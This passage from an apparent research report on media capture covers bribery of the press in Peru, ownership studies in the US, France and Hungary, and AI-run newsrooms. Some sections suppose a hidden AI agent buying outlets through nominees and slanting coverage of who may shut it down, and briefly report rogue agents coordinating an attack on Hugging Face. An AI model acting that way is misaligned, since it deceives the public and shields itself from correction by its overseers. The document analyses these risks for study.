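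This reversal depends on how revenue relates to readership. Besley and Prat had already tried a version in which some voters stay uninformed, and competition still protected the press. Trombetta and Rossignoli explain that this was because revenue in that version rose only in proportion to readership. They cite the economist Julia Cagé's research on French local newspapers, which found that a new competitor reduced existing papers' circulation by nearly 20% and their revenue by 38 to 43%. This is close to what would happen if revenue rose with the square of readership, since losing 20% of readers would then cut revenue by 36%. Revenue is probably closer to proportional for a website that earns a fixed sum per page view, so Besley and Prat's more hopeful result fits such sites better.

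Trombetta and Rossignoli find further support in a study of Italian towns, where incumbents were more likely to win re-election after a new local newspaper appeared. This could be a sign of capture, or closer coverage might have made mayors govern better. Besley and Prat's extension allows for the second explanation, so the result does not distinguish between the two models.

The captor's hundred outlets can also help the politician when many voters pay little attention to politics. In an appendix, Trombetta and Rossignoli add outlets that never report on politics. These make capture easier because they occupy readers who might otherwise have come across the scandal by chance. If 40% of voters follow politics, the politician survives without bribing anyone once there are five such outlets for every one that reports. Against twelve honest outlets, sixty would be enough, and the captor has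 a hundred. But this calculation assumes that casual readers are spread evenly over all 112 sites, and most new sites have hardly any readers. The captor would need to attract an audience first, which is one reason to buy an established name.

In Besley and Prat's model, outlets can hide news but cannot invent it. Trombetta and Rossignoli let outlets fabricate scandals that readers cannot tell from real ones. Buying an outlet's silence then costs the same as before, but honest politicians have to pay too. This holds only if outlets care only about profit and honest and dishonest politicians are equally willing to pay. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet examine when outlets would publish falsehoods. If half of readers can recognise a false story, and both halves value news equally, their condition implies that outlets stick to the truth as long as a false story costs more than half as much to produce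 as a true one. AI could push that cost below half. A captor might then save money on bribes, because readers who have seen many invented scandals have less reason to believe a real one.

The model's voters are also rational, and know that somebody may have bought the press. Suppose half of all politicians are honest, and a free press would find proof against 80% of the dishonest ones. If the press reports nothing, a voter who knows it is captured learns nothing and still gives the politician a 50% chance of being honest, while a voter who wrongly believes it is free puts the chance at 83%. A captor therefore gains more from the press's silence when nobody suspects the capture, even before allowing for readers who pay little attention to ownership.

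### What Montesinos paid

Peru has an unusually detailed record of what bribes actually cost, because Vladimiro Montesinos demanded receipts and had the meetings filmed. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to study the last three years of the Fujimori government, from 1998 to 2000. Television channels together received more than $3 million a month, including $1.5 million for Channel 4, which had the most viewers. A majority in Congress cost less than $300,000 a month. The judges cost about $250,000, although that figure is partly a guess because the records are incomplete.

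Besley and Prat's reasoning explains much of the gap between the bribes paid to channels and those paid to politicians and judges. Fujimori's party was ten votes short of a majority, and Montesinos could choose from 69 opposition members. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three judges out of five. If one politician or judge asked for too much, he could approach another. But any widely watched channel could expose him by itself, so he had to satisfy all of them. A simpler explanation is that the channels' owners were too rich to notice a few thousand dollars, but McMillan and Zoido doubt that this fully explains the gap, since the channels were heavily in debt. According to other accounts, the owners took the money because of those debts, which fits the prediction that a poor press is cheaper to buy.

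Montesinos also had to supervise the channels he bribed. His contract with Channel 2, at $500,000 a month, let him review the headlines before each broadcast, and he had people transcribing the news around the clock to check that the channels complied. An AI agent could do that checking for very little money, which would remove one practical cost of capture.

Montesinos also captured a channel by changing its ownership. Baruch Ivcher, who had controlled Channel 2, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. The government revoked his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a television channel, and a friendly judge handed control to the minority shareholders. The seizure led to protests in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned it. The payments continued, with the $500,000 a month going to the new owners, so a captor who takes over an outlet through other people may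 have to keep paying them.

The record fits less well with the prediction that only strong reporters get captured. Montesinos did not bribe the newspapers El Comercio and La República or the magazine Caretas, which kept investigating the government despite harassment by officials. But he did pay tabloids, including El Tío, which received $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline. He was buying propaganda as well as silence, and the model covers only silence. He also cared more about reach than about the quality of the reporting, and dismissed El Comercio because it printed only 80,000 copies. McMillan and Zoido point out that its owners may have been impossible to bribe anyway.

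Montesinos ignored small outlets, as Trombetta and Rossignoli's model would recommend, and this eventually ruined him. In September 2000 Channel N, a cable channel that belonged to El Comercio and had only tens of thousands of viewers, began showing a video of him paying a congressman to change sides. The bribed channels then broadcast it too, despite his threats, and the government collapsed. McMillan and Zoido suggest that by then too many people had heard about the tape for the other channels to ignore it. Channel N informed the country, but it had a video that was very hard to explain away, and it needed the larger channels to break their agreements with Montesinos. If AI agents had been running those channels under a standing instruction to avoid the subject, the story might have stayed on cable until an owner changed the instruction.

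## What happens to the news when the owner changes: evidence from human owners

Few people who influence the news leave records like those of Montesinos, so researchers usually must look for an owner's influence in the coverage itself. Comparing an outlet's coverage before and after a sale is not enough, because the events it covers change too. A newspaper sold the year before an election will probably carry more politics after the sale, whoever owns it. Many of the best studies therefore use a difference-in-differences design. The researcher measures how much the sold outlet's coverage changed, subtracts the change at a similar outlet that kept its owner, and attributes the remainder to the new owner.

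Archer and Clinton (2017), in *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, applied this method to Rupert Murdoch's purchase of the Wall Street Journal in August 2007. Their coders read every weekday front-page story and unsigned editorial in the Journal and the New York Times for 2007 and 2008, plus three months of 2004. The share of the Journal's front-page stories that were about politics rose by 17.3 percentage points, from 29.9% in the months before the sale to 47.1% afterwards. At the Times, the share rose by 6.8 points, from 59.8% to 66.6%. The difference between the two rises, about 10.5 points, is the estimated effect of the new owner. The share of the Journal's editorials that were political did not change significantly relative to the Times, probably because about 80% of editorials at both papers were already political.

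The 2008 presidential election could have affected the two papers differently, so Archer and Clinton repeated the analysis without any stories about candidates or campaigns. The Journal's share still rose by 16.4 points, compared with 4.9 at the Times. Comparisons with USA Today and the Washington Post gave similar results.

Archer and Clinton's study is good evidence that a new owner can change a large newspaper's coverage within a year and a half, but it doesn't show that Murdoch captured the Journal or that readers lost anything. Archer and Clinton counted political stories but did not measure their tone, and readers may have wanted more politics on the front page. The Journal's circulation held steady between 2007 and 2008, while circulation at the Times fell by 3.6%.

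### Local television under three owners

One sale cannot show whether coverage changed because the paper had a new owner or because the new owner was Rupert Murdoch. American local television offers better evidence because three companies, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, bought more than 200 stations between 2010 and 2020.

*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) notes that most earlier research concentrated on Sinclair, whose leadership is openly conservative. In a 2019 study, Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain compared a small group of stations that Sinclair bought in September 2017 with rival stations in the same markets. National politics gained about three percentage points of airtime, a quarter of its usual share, and local politics lost about 1.5 points. The wording of national political stories also moved to the right, by about one standard deviation across local stations.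 The average audience fell by roughly 600 households, against a typical audience of 25,000, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

Some of this change probably came from saving money rather than from politics, because a segment on national politics can run on every station a company owns. The stations also spent more time on scandals involving Donald Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have played down. They spent no more time on crime, a subject that might help conservatives but needs local reporters.

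Other large chains did not behave in the same way after buying stations, which suggests that cost is not the whole explanation. Martin and colleagues counted mentions of local places in newscast transcripts from 723 stations between 2013 and 2019, and found an average of about 15 per newscast. The count fell by 1.5 after a Sinclair purchase and rose by between 1 and 1.4 after a Nexstar purchase, while Gray's purchases had no detectable effect. Mentions of local politicians moved in the same directions but by proportionally much more, around 30 to 40% of their usual level.

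The three companies are of similar size, and Sinclair and Nexstar bought similar kinds of station. Both lengthened the advertising breaks, as one would expect of owners who want more revenue. Martin and colleagues suspect that the difference in news coverage comes from aims other than profit. A conservative family controls Sinclair, and the company's executives donate mostly to Republicans, while Nexstar has no controlling shareholder and its political action committee splits its donations evenly between the parties. This explanation is hard to test with only three owners to compare, but the results rule out the simpler idea that any large chain will cut local news.

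Viewers hardly reacted to any of the three. Martin and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than 2.7% in Sinclair's ratings. A station usually keeps its presenters, schedule and branding after a sale, so many viewers may never learn that it was sold.

### What the staff do

New owners rarely write the news themselves, so they depend on the people who do. Archer and Clinton cite research on Arthur Hays Sulzberger, the owner and publisher of the New York Times, who sent his top editor 156 story suggestions between 1956 and 1962. The editor sometimes forwarded Sulzberger's memos to the staff as if he had written them himself.

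The most detailed evidence on how staff respond comes from France, where the billionaire Vincent Bolloré took control of three television channels in 2015 as the main shareholder of the media group Vivendi. *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 2.1 million French television and radio programmes from 2002 to 2020 and classifies their guests by politics, including activists, think-tank commentators and public intellectuals as well as politicians. Bolloré's takeover raised the radical right's share of political speaking time by 5.5 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 7.6% on channels he did not own. The increase was much larger at his news channel, CNews, where the paper's 2022 version put it at nearly 15 points by 2019–20.

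Bolloré could have achieved this by replacing the presenters or by getting the existing ones to invite different guests. To separate the two, Cagé and colleagues compared each presenter's programmes on the same channel before and after the takeover. The shift was almost as large as the overall shift, so presenters who stayed had adapted nearly completely. Many others left. A presenter's chance of staying fell by 15 percentage points, from 51%, and the departures were concentrated among journalists who worked on news programmes and interviewed political guests. Most of those who left did not reappear on any channel in the data.

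Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Bias in the Media*, added salary records and found that Bolloré paid almost nothing extra to the journalists who adapted. They attribute this to journalists' weak bargaining power in an industry in crisis. They also followed thousands of journalists who moved between outlets, and attribute about three-quarters of the differences in political coverage to decisions by the outlet and only a minor part to journalists' own preferences.

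A strike did not stop Bolloré either. Staff at the Sunday newspaper Journal du Dimanche went on strike for forty days in 2023 after he imposed an editor who had supported the far-right politician Éric Zemmour. According to the International Press Institute, about 60 journalists then left and the editor stayed, because the staff had no formal right to a say over a change of editorial policy. Readers could at least see from the strike that something had changed.

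French broadcasters must also give a fair hearing to different political views, but the regulator had measured this by counting politicians' airtime. Cagé and colleagues found a larger shift on Bolloré's channels when they included guests who were politically active but not politicians, which suggests that the channels used such guests to get round the rule. Bolloré had controlled CNews for more than eight years by February 2024, when France's highest administrative court told the regulator to take account of everyone who appears in a channel's programmes and to reconsider its decision not to act against CNews, as CEPR's *Preserving media pluralism* recounts.

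### Stories about the owner's own interests

The changes at the Journal, Sinclair and CNews were broad. An owner may care much more about a handful of stories, such as those about a law that affects the owner's profits. These stories are harder to study because there are so few of them.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits on how many American television stations one company could own. Gilens and Hertzman (2000), in *Corporate ownership and news bias*, compared newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from looser limits with newspapers whose owners did not. The two groups covered the law substantially differently, and Archer and Clinton cite the study as evidence that owners with a financial stake cover such subjects to their own benefit. All the newspapers were covering the same law at the same time, so differences in the events they reported cannot explain the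 result. But no newspaper changed owners, and companies that owned television stations may have run different kinds of newspaper to begin with.

*Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands* explains that firmer proof is rare because owners who want to bias the news have every reason to do it in ways that nobody can verify. The 1996 Act may have been a partial exception because broadcasters had so little time to act and so much to gain, including free use of airwaves valued at $11 billion to $70 billion. The paper argues that regulators and courts should stop waiting for a "smoking gun" and accept the appearance of bias as evidence. This standard would catch more hidden influence, but it could also penalise an owner whose editors had reached the same opinion independently.

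Hungary offers stronger evidence because owners' interests there changed on known dates. In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2017) studied advertising and news coverage between 1994 and 2016. For most of that period, the investor Lajos Simicska controlled most of the media connected to the political right. He had been a college roommate of Viktor Orbán, the right-wing prime minister. Szeidl and Szucs compared where state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, placed their advertising with where private firms placed theirs.

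| Event | Outlets affected | Share of state-owned firms' advertising | Share of private firms' advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbán's party wins the 2010 election | Billboards that Simicska's group had bought in 2009 | Rose from 30% to over 80% | Stayed below 30% |
| Simicska's group buys a free newspaper in 2011 | Metropol | Rose from 20% to 50% in one month | Stayed low |
| Simicska and Orbán fall out in February 2015 | Metropol and the daily Magyar Nemzet | Fell from 60% to 20% | Did not change |

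Metropol's readers could not have become so much more attractive to advertisers in a month, and private firms evidently did not think they had. A preference for conservative journalism doesn't explain the spending on billboards either, because billboards carry no articles.

In exchange, the newspapers adjusted their coverage of corruption. Before the falling-out, Magyar Nemzet wrote about government scandals as rarely as a smaller right-leaning daily that had no link to Simicska. Afterwards it wrote about them far more, as much as the main left-leaning daily did. The paper had the same owner throughout, but he no longer had a reason to protect the government. However, several of its leading journalists resigned on the day of the falling-out, and the change of staff may explain part of the increase. In 2016, a business group connected to an ally of Orbán bought Origo, one of the country's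 two leading news portals. Origo's corruption coverage then fell relative to that of a similar portal.

Szeidl and Szucs also estimate that each dollar of advertising for a connected outlet cost the government about $1.90, because the advertising went to the wrong places. This is an estimate of τ, the transaction cost in Besley and Prat's model. With τ at 1.9, silencing the twelve outlets in the earlier example would cost 228 instead of 120. The Hungarian government evidently thought favourable coverage was worth the extra cost. In the published version of their study, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) try to separate the effect of owners' political beliefs from that of exchanging favours, and find that both were important.

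The evidence from two other cases is suggestive but less rigorous. Sheldon Adelson bought the Las Vegas Review-Journal in 2015 and at first kept the purchase secret, according to The Media Online. Archer and Clinton report that reporters and editors left because of new restrictions at the paper, particularly on covering Adelson's business, legal and political affairs. In France, a senior executive at the public broadcaster, quoted by ThePrint, accuses Bolloré of using his outlets to attack public broadcasting in the hope that a far-right government would reward him with more licences. Bolloré denies being at war with public broadcasters. The accusation comes from a competitor, but researchers could test it by comparing CNews's coverage of public broadcasting with its coverage of subjects in which Bolloré has no commercial stake.

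### From coverage to votes

An owner can change what an outlet publishes more easily than what its audience thinks. The best evidence that an owner can do both comes from Israel Hayom, Adelson's free daily. The political scientists Guy Grossman, Yotam Margalit and Tamar Mitts compared hundreds of its issues with those of Yediot, a mainstream centrist newspaper (*Media Ownership as a Political Investment*, The Journal of Politics Blog). Israel Hayom leaned further right in how it reported the same events, which subjects it covered and which pictures it printed.

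Slanted newspapers usually attract readers who already agree with them, so a link between readership and votes is weak evidence that a paper changed anyone's vote. Israel Hayom, which loses about $27 million a year, partly avoids this problem because its distributors handed it out free across the country. Within four years it was the most widely read paper, with many readers on the centre and left. Grossman, Margalit and Mitts estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's readership raised the right-wing parties' vote share by about 1.5 to 2% in 2013 and 2015. Turnout didn't change, so the paper seems to have worked mainly by persuading people. The result also held when the researchers based their estimates on how widely people had read Yediot before Israel Hayom existed, which helps address the concern that right-leaning towns took to the paper faster.

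Control of news outlets has had less clear effects in other cases. Martin and colleagues found no clear effect of the American station purchases on whether voters could recognise or judge their member of Congress. They did find that television coverage matters for this knowledge, but most markets have three or four stations that produce news, and each purchase changed only one of them. In Hungary, Orbán's opponents won the broadest election victory in the country's democratic history in 2026, after 16 years in which his allies had gained control of much of the press. Transitions' *Diminishing Returns on Media Capture* lists economic mismanagement and corruption among the causes. The defeat shows that control of the press does not make up for a bad economy, but we cannot infer from it how many votes the captured outlets had won for him in earlier elections, or how much worse he might have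 done without them.

### Readers' politics and owners' politics

The best-known study of American newspapers, by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro in 2010, reached a very different conclusion about owners. As Cagé and colleagues summarise it, the study found support for the idea that papers differ politically because their local readers have different views, rather than because their owners do. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated the slant that would earn each paper the most money and compared it with its actual slant. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less.

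Other research supports this. *Billionaires and local news* (2024), a study of the biotech billionaire Patrick Soon-Shiong's purchase of the Los Angeles Times, acknowledges Bailard's (2022) finding that readers' demand strongly influences local papers. Szeidl and Szucs cite a 2015 study, also by Gentzkow and Shapiro with two colleagues, that found essentially no evidence of capture in American newspapers of earlier periods.

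These results are compatible with the evidence from Sinclair, France and Hungary, partly because the studies measure different things. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured a newspaper's average slant across all its political coverage. Suppose a paper prints 1,000 political stories a year and ten of them affect its owner's business. If the owner had all ten rewritten, the paper's average slant would barely change, but readers would be misled on the stories where the owner was least trustworthy. Average slant can therefore mainly reflect readers' tastes even at a paper that suppresses every story about its owner.

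An owner's effect on slant also depends on motive. Owners who want only profit will all give readers what they like, so knowing which of them owns an outlet does little to predict its slant. Ownership predicts slant better when owners want different things, as Sinclair and Nexstar seem to. The share of slant that owners explain in a study therefore depends on which owners it includes. We could learn little about Adelson or Bolloré from a sample made up mostly of commercial chains.

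The market determines how much an owner loses by ignoring the audience. A city newspaper that depends on subscribers has good reason to match their politics. Local television viewers also want the weather, sport and traffic, and may put up with political coverage they would not have chosen. Readers of a free newspaper have no subscription to cancel. Baum and Zhukov's *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict* examined 591,532 articles from 2,505 newspapers in 116 countries and found that papers with a common owner covered foreign wars more alike. Market pressure influenced coverage more in countries with a free press, while common ownership had more influence in countries without one.

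Readers probably influence everyday political coverage at a commercial newspaper in a free country more than the owner does. The owner has more influence when the audience is unlikely to notice or leave, when someone is willing to cover the losses, or when a story affects the owner directly.

### Whether researchers could detect an AI owner

No comparable study of an AI owner exists, and the methods used to study human owners would be hard to apply to an AI-owned outlet if one were ever found.

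Researchers need to know who the owner is. Gilens and Hertzman could sort newspapers by their owners' financial interests only because those owners and interests were public. An AI agent that bought an outlet through a nominee would appear in the data as an ordinary investor with no obvious stake in anything. Researchers could work backwards, looking for subjects that an outlet covers differently from its rivals and asking who benefits. But a search through hundreds of subjects will turn up a few odd patterns by chance, so they would need to check any pattern against later coverage.

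These studies also need a date for the change they measure. Murdoch's purchase was public, and so was Simicska's falling-out with Orbán in Hungary. An agent might gain control gradually, for example by taking over the management of a company that already owned a newspaper, without any sale to mark the change. An AI-run newsroom would be easier to study in one respect if its operator kept records, because researchers could use the dates when someone replaced the model or rewrote its standing instructions as they now use the date of a sale.

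The comparison outlets may be the biggest problem. A difference-in-differences study is reliable only if the influence being studied did not reach them. If a sold newspaper and its rival both relied on the same AI model, and an update cut coverage of some subject by ten percentage points at both, the estimated effect would be zero. Researchers would have to choose comparison outlets that used a different model or had human editors, and these may become harder to find.

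### What would restrain an AI owner

Staff resistance, the need for money and concern for reputation restrain human owners to some extent. The evidence suggests that each restraint is weaker than journalists might hope, but not all of them get weaker when the owner is an AI.

If an AI agent bought a newspaper with human reporters, they could resist it as they could any other owner, and they might also notice that nobody had met it. An AI-run newsroom would lack this check. The French studies imply that the loss for day-to-day coverage might be modest, since presenters who stayed complied almost fully and with little inducement. The greater loss would be the warning that staff give to outsiders. French readers learned about the new editor at the Journal du Dimanche through forty days of strikes, whereas a change to an agent's instructions causes no strike. A model might refuse some instructions,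 but the public would not hear about the refusal unless the model could contact someone outside the newsroom.

The need for money would restrain many AI owners more than it restrains billionaires. At its height, Truth Terminal held more than $1 million on paper, which would have covered about two weeks of Israel Hayom's losses. But an AI-run site without a print edition or reporters' salaries needs far less money, and a human principal might pay its bills. Cheap production could even reverse Sinclair's cut in local politics coverage. If the company made that cut partly because local reporting costs more than a shared national segment, agents that can summarise council papers for very little would remove that reason, though they would not replace a reporter who talks to people in the town.

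The need for revenue also restrains an owner only if the audience reacts to changes in the news, and viewers of the American stations hardly did. An AI owner would benefit from the same lack of reaction.

Some members of the Bancroft family, which had controlled the Wall Street Journal since 1902, resisted selling to Murdoch because they worried about how he would run it, even though he offered 67% more than the market price of the shares. Owners with a family name or other businesses to protect have something to lose from a scandal. A hidden AI owner has no public name, so the disgrace from a scandal would fall on its nominee and the newspaper, and the agent could buy another newspaper with whatever money it had left.

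The newspaper's reputation would still matter to the agent, because an owner who distorts everything soon loses the readers' trust that makes the paper useful. The agent would therefore have reason to slant only a few stories. It could do this more precisely than a human owner, because it could read every draft before publication and change only those that mattered to it.

The evidence from the Telecommunications Act and Hungary suggests that an owner with a particular stake will distort coverage most on stories that affect its interests. If an AI agent owned a newspaper on behalf of a chipmaker, the paper's reporting on export controls would deserve more suspicion than its reporting on school budgets. If the agent had aims of its own, the stories to check would be those about who may shut it down or take its money. Bolloré and Sinclair changed political coverage more broadly, and an AI owner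 with a general ideological aim might do the same.

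## Inside an AI-run newsroom: who decides what becomes news

The choices that software makes in an AI-run newsroom are shaped mainly by the publisher's instructions, the developer's training of the model, and the texts the agents read. An outsider has to examine these influences to find out whom the newsroom serves.

Kahn reports that the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya has recorded about 30 AI-run outlets worldwide in Jindex.ai, her database of AI projects. Two of them give people very different roles. Ryan Merket, a technology entrepreneur, founded RuntimeWire in the United States in May 2026 and signs its stories. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, agents choose, write and check the stories, and no human approves them before publication. Its publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules. Most of what follows about both outlets comes from their founders.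 Kahn did not audit their accuracy, as Abu-Fadel notes in an article that an AI drafted and she edited.

### Gathering

In an August 2026 talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI disclosed that its rogue agents had used a message board to discuss their attack on Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. RuntimeWire had nobody there. Merket told Gizmodo, in *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, that he was scrolling through X when he saw a photo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, showing a QR code for the talk's live captions. Merket captured a transcript, judged it newsworthy and gave it to his agents, which compared it with information about the speakers, official materials and existing records of the incident.

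RuntimeWire published its first version about six minutes after the transcript was submitted. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026) quotes Wired's Kate Knibbs admitting that RuntimeWire beat Wired, which had a reporter covering the talk, by more than three hours.

Agents wrote the story, but a person found the lead and decided that it was news. OpenAI also influenced the story, because the transcript was the company's account of its own failure. In six minutes the agents could compare that account with documents already online, but anyone at Hugging Face would hardly have had time to answer a question. Human reporters who rush have the same problem, but it is worse for agents that work only from text, because organisations with press offices publish plenty of it and their critics may not.

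Redazione Zero gathers its news without human involvement. Every morning, one agent using an Anthropic model and another using an OpenAI model search separately, and automated checks filter what they find. Two agents should miss fewer stories than one, but this depends on how the system combines their lists. Suppose each agent misses 10% of important stories, independently of the other. The system would then miss 1% if it considers every story that either agent finds, but 19% if it considers only stories that both find. The choice matters most for news about AI companies, because under the second rule the agent using an OpenAI model could keep out a story about OpenAI by leaving it off its list.

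Publishers also influence the news by choosing which sources their agents monitor. At gentic.news, an AI-run site that does not review articles individually before publication, a person selects the news feeds and X accounts the software follows, according to gentic.news' *Transparency & Trust*. Moj Kraj, a Croatian outlet, uses more than 2,000 sources to cover over 124 localities, or about 16 for each. If most of a town's sources are official, the agents will receive mainly the officials' account of the town, even if the publisher has no interest in protecting those officials.

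### Selection

In its first 11 weeks, RuntimeWire published 1,627 of the 71,796 stories its system wrote, or 2.3%. The technology journalist Mathew Ingram reports these figures from Merket in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*. The system averaged more than 900 drafts a day. Merket could not have read them all, because even one minute on each would have taken him over fifteen hours a day. Software must therefore have discarded most of them under rules that he set.

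RuntimeWire promises on its ethics page, as quoted by Gizmodo, that "the pipeline starts and ends with people". Merket told Ingram that a human editor makes the final call, but he also told Kahn that his job includes deciding what the system may publish automatically. These statements are compatible only if making the final call includes writing a rule under which the system later publishes stories without him. The difference between approving each story and writing a rule matters for capture, because if a rule discarded every draft critical of one company, readers would see no sign of it on the site.

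Redazione Zero's public editorial charter bans crime and court reporting, limits health coverage and forbids any detail that could identify a minor. Salmeri made the rules strictest where his own responsibility is greatest. Banning court reporting is a sensible precaution when software writes about people who may be innocent, but applied literally, the ban would also keep a minister's bribery trial off the site. Someone seeking to capture the outlet might want that omission, though here readers can look up the rule and get their court news elsewhere.

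No charter can specify every choice. An instruction to pick important stories leaves the model to decide what is important, which it does largely according to its training. At Moj Kraj, the developer Tihomir Jauk has drafts scored on several factors, including neutrality, and only 20 to 30 of about 100 a day pass. Jauk sets the threshold, but if a model does the scoring, its standard of neutrality comes mostly from its training. If it treats the government's description of a dispute as neutral, drafts that adopt the protesters' description would score lower. Nobody at the outlet would have chosen that leaning, and the rejections would look like routine quality control.

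A publisher can also delegate editorial policy to an agent. At RCTV (2026), another AI-run publication, an editor-in-chief agent sets the policy, assigns coverage, does the final review and publishes the articles. The human owner could presumably still overrule the agent, but a reader who finds a slant would have to ask whether it came from the owner's instructions or from a policy the agent wrote afterwards.

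### Drafting and checking

Merket's agents write without names or personalities, but other publishers give theirs a point of view. The Dissent, an AI-run site about San Francisco, has a sports writer called Sal Moreno, whose description includes the phrase "no Rogan-style credulity, no right-coded grift". Ingram takes the description from Wired's report on the site. The phrase is a small example of political slant in an assigned goal, because it directs the agent to be suspicious of dubious claims from the right without mentioning those from the left. The site's founder, Dakota Carrasco, is open about this, but another publisher could put the same phrase in a private prompt and present the result as plain sports news.

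Reviewers disagree about the quality of AI-written drafts. Ingram found RuntimeWire's Black Hat article clear and comprehensive, and would not have known that AI wrote it, while Gizmodo called its tone flat and said it lacked a human reporter's insight. Both were judging the prose, but fluent writing is weak evidence of accuracy or fairness because a model can clearly describe a one-sided set of documents.

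At Redazione Zero, separate AI verifiers check each article and can block publication. They can catch a wrong date or a claim that the sources do not support. They are less effective against slant, because an accurate article can still leave out the most important fact. A verifier that uses the same model as the writer may also accept the omission for the same reason the writer made it.

### Publication and correction

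Other AI-run newsrooms rely more on human review. In Arizona, Tucson Daily Brief automatically publishes routine items collected from news feeds, while its founder, Nicholas De Leon, edits and fact-checks every draft about town hall meetings. He considers those drafts about 90% ready for publication. At Journal Métro in Montreal, the editor-in-chief and only human employee, Olivier Robichaud, verifies every article before it appears.

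Human review may be less independent than it sounds. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviews about 200 works on AI and editorial authority and concludes that journalists gradually hand over judgement to language models without any formal decision, partly because people tend to trust automated output. An editor who reads fluent, nearly finished drafts all day will probably fix their errors but seldom ask what they leave out. The review interprets other people's research, so it does not show how often this happens at Journal Métro or Tucson Daily Brief.

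Readers of Redazione Zero can dispute a published article and should get a reply within two days, according to Abu-Fadel. Salmeri himself decides whether to correct or withdraw it, because he does not think the system should rule on its own conduct. By October 2026 the site had published four corrections, including one for a misinterpreted fact-check. So few corrections could mean that the articles are accurate or that few people check them. The procedure also depends on readers noticing something wrong, so it would rarely reveal a story that the agents ignored.

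### An experiment with AI gatekeepers

Journalism scholars use "gatekeeping" for deciding which events become news and which do not, and also for choosing among sources. Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026), in *Robo-Reporters*, tested how the design of an AI agent affects its choice of sources. They built four agents from the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and gave them the same tools for searching the web, reading pages and assessing credibility. The designs differed in how they organised the work:

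- The single-model agent planned and completed each task in one continuous process.
- LangChain moved through five fixed stages, from analysing the task to formatting the answer.
- CrewAI divided the work between a researcher, a writer and an editor that could ask for revisions.
- AutoGPT set its own subgoals and kept revising until it judged the result satisfactory.

Each agent attempted 50 tasks once without human help, for a total of 200 runs. The tasks were split evenly across five levels of difficulty: checking a fact, summarising an event, building a timeline, comparing sources, and investigating hidden connections such as conflicts of interest. Kraishan and colleagues researched the correct answers themselves, and software scored the agents' answers by matching keywords and meaning.

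| Design | Average time | Accuracy | Sources cited per task | Wikipedia's share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 35.5 seconds | 75.5% | 4.2 | 10.4% |
| LangChain | 30.0 seconds | 76.9% | 3.0 | 16.1% |
| CrewAI | 60.5 seconds | 84.7% | 2.5 | 20.2% |
| AutoGPT | 35.0 seconds | 70.6% | 3.5 | 20.3% |

CrewAI took significantly longer than the others. It was also the most accurate, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. If all four designs were equally accurate, differences this large would appear by chance in about 7% of such experiments. Kraishan and colleagues recommend the multi-agent design to newsrooms that put accuracy first, which is a reasonable guess but needs a larger test.

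The single-model agent recorded every source it consulted, so its choices can be traced. On average it found 15 sources, read about 7 in full and cited about 4, rejecting 72% of what it found. It cited 64% of the high-authority sources it consulted, 42% of general news sources and 18% of personal blogs. Favouring high-authority sources is a sensible way to avoid rumours, but it could disadvantage a whistleblower who publishes on a blog and help an official body that is wrong. Kraishan and colleagues also report that the agent cited 55% of recent sources and 38% of older ones. Both figures are higher than its overall citation rate of 28%, which would be impossible if every source counted as either recent or older, so the detailed percentages need some caution.

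The designs did not differ significantly in the types of source they cited. All four relied mainly on news outlets, followed by Wikipedia and other reference works, and Wikipedia was the most-cited site for each. This is consistent with the shared model and search tools influencing the choice of sources more than the organisation of the agents does, but the experiment cannot establish that because it never varied the model or the tools. The single-model agent cited the widest range of websites, 139 against CrewAI's 94, but it also made far more citations, which would widen the range even if both designs chose sources in the same way.

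The experiment's main limitation as evidence on media capture is that the researchers assigned the stories. Someone trying to control a newsroom would most want to prevent the decision to investigate a company's conflicts of interest, and the researchers had already made that decision for the agents. The experiment also did not measure political slant. The closest measure was how often the answers acknowledged alternative perspectives, which ranged from 2% to 12% across the designs. That is low, but some tasks, such as confirming a fact, may not have needed another perspective.

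Researchers could test story selection directly by giving several models the same thousand documents and the same instruction to choose twenty. Repeating the test would show how much each model's choices vary by chance, and consistent differences between models beyond that variation would suggest biases from training. Researchers could then swap the names of two companies in otherwise identical documents. If a model selected a damaging document less often when it named the model's own developer, that would be good evidence of bias towards the developer.

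### How many outlets can miss the same story

Suppose each of twelve newsrooms misses 10% of important stories. If they miss them independently, the chance that all twelve miss a given story is one in a trillion. Now suppose they all use the same model, which misses 5% of important stories whatever the publisher's instructions. Each newsroom still misses 10% overall, but even if the remaining misses are independent, all twelve miss about one important story in twenty. Adding another hundred newsrooms with the same model would not reduce that figure.

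Actual outlets differ more than this example assumes. RuntimeWire covers start-ups and The Dissent covers San Francisco, and different instructions can lead the same model to different stories. But if several publishers bought the same ready-made system, they could share its rules for scoring and rejecting stories as well as a model. Gianni Rusconi reports on one such product, ProofPress, which is marketed in Italy as a way to automate a newsroom's entire workflow.

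When agents read one another's articles, several articles can seem to confirm what is really one error. After RuntimeWire published its Black Hat story, Citybiz, a site that carries paid press releases, ran its own AI-written version. A verifier looking for confirmation might count the two articles as separate sources even if both came from the same transcript. The Dissent makes such chains harder to trace because it does not link to its sources.

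Human reporters also follow one another, as business journalists did before the 2008 financial crisis, but any newsroom might employ a sceptic. Adding more copies of the same model adds no new judgement. A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. However, models from different developers have probably learned from much of the same text, so a second model is likely to offer less protection than the one-in-a-trillion calculation implies.

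### Human staff or inspectable logs

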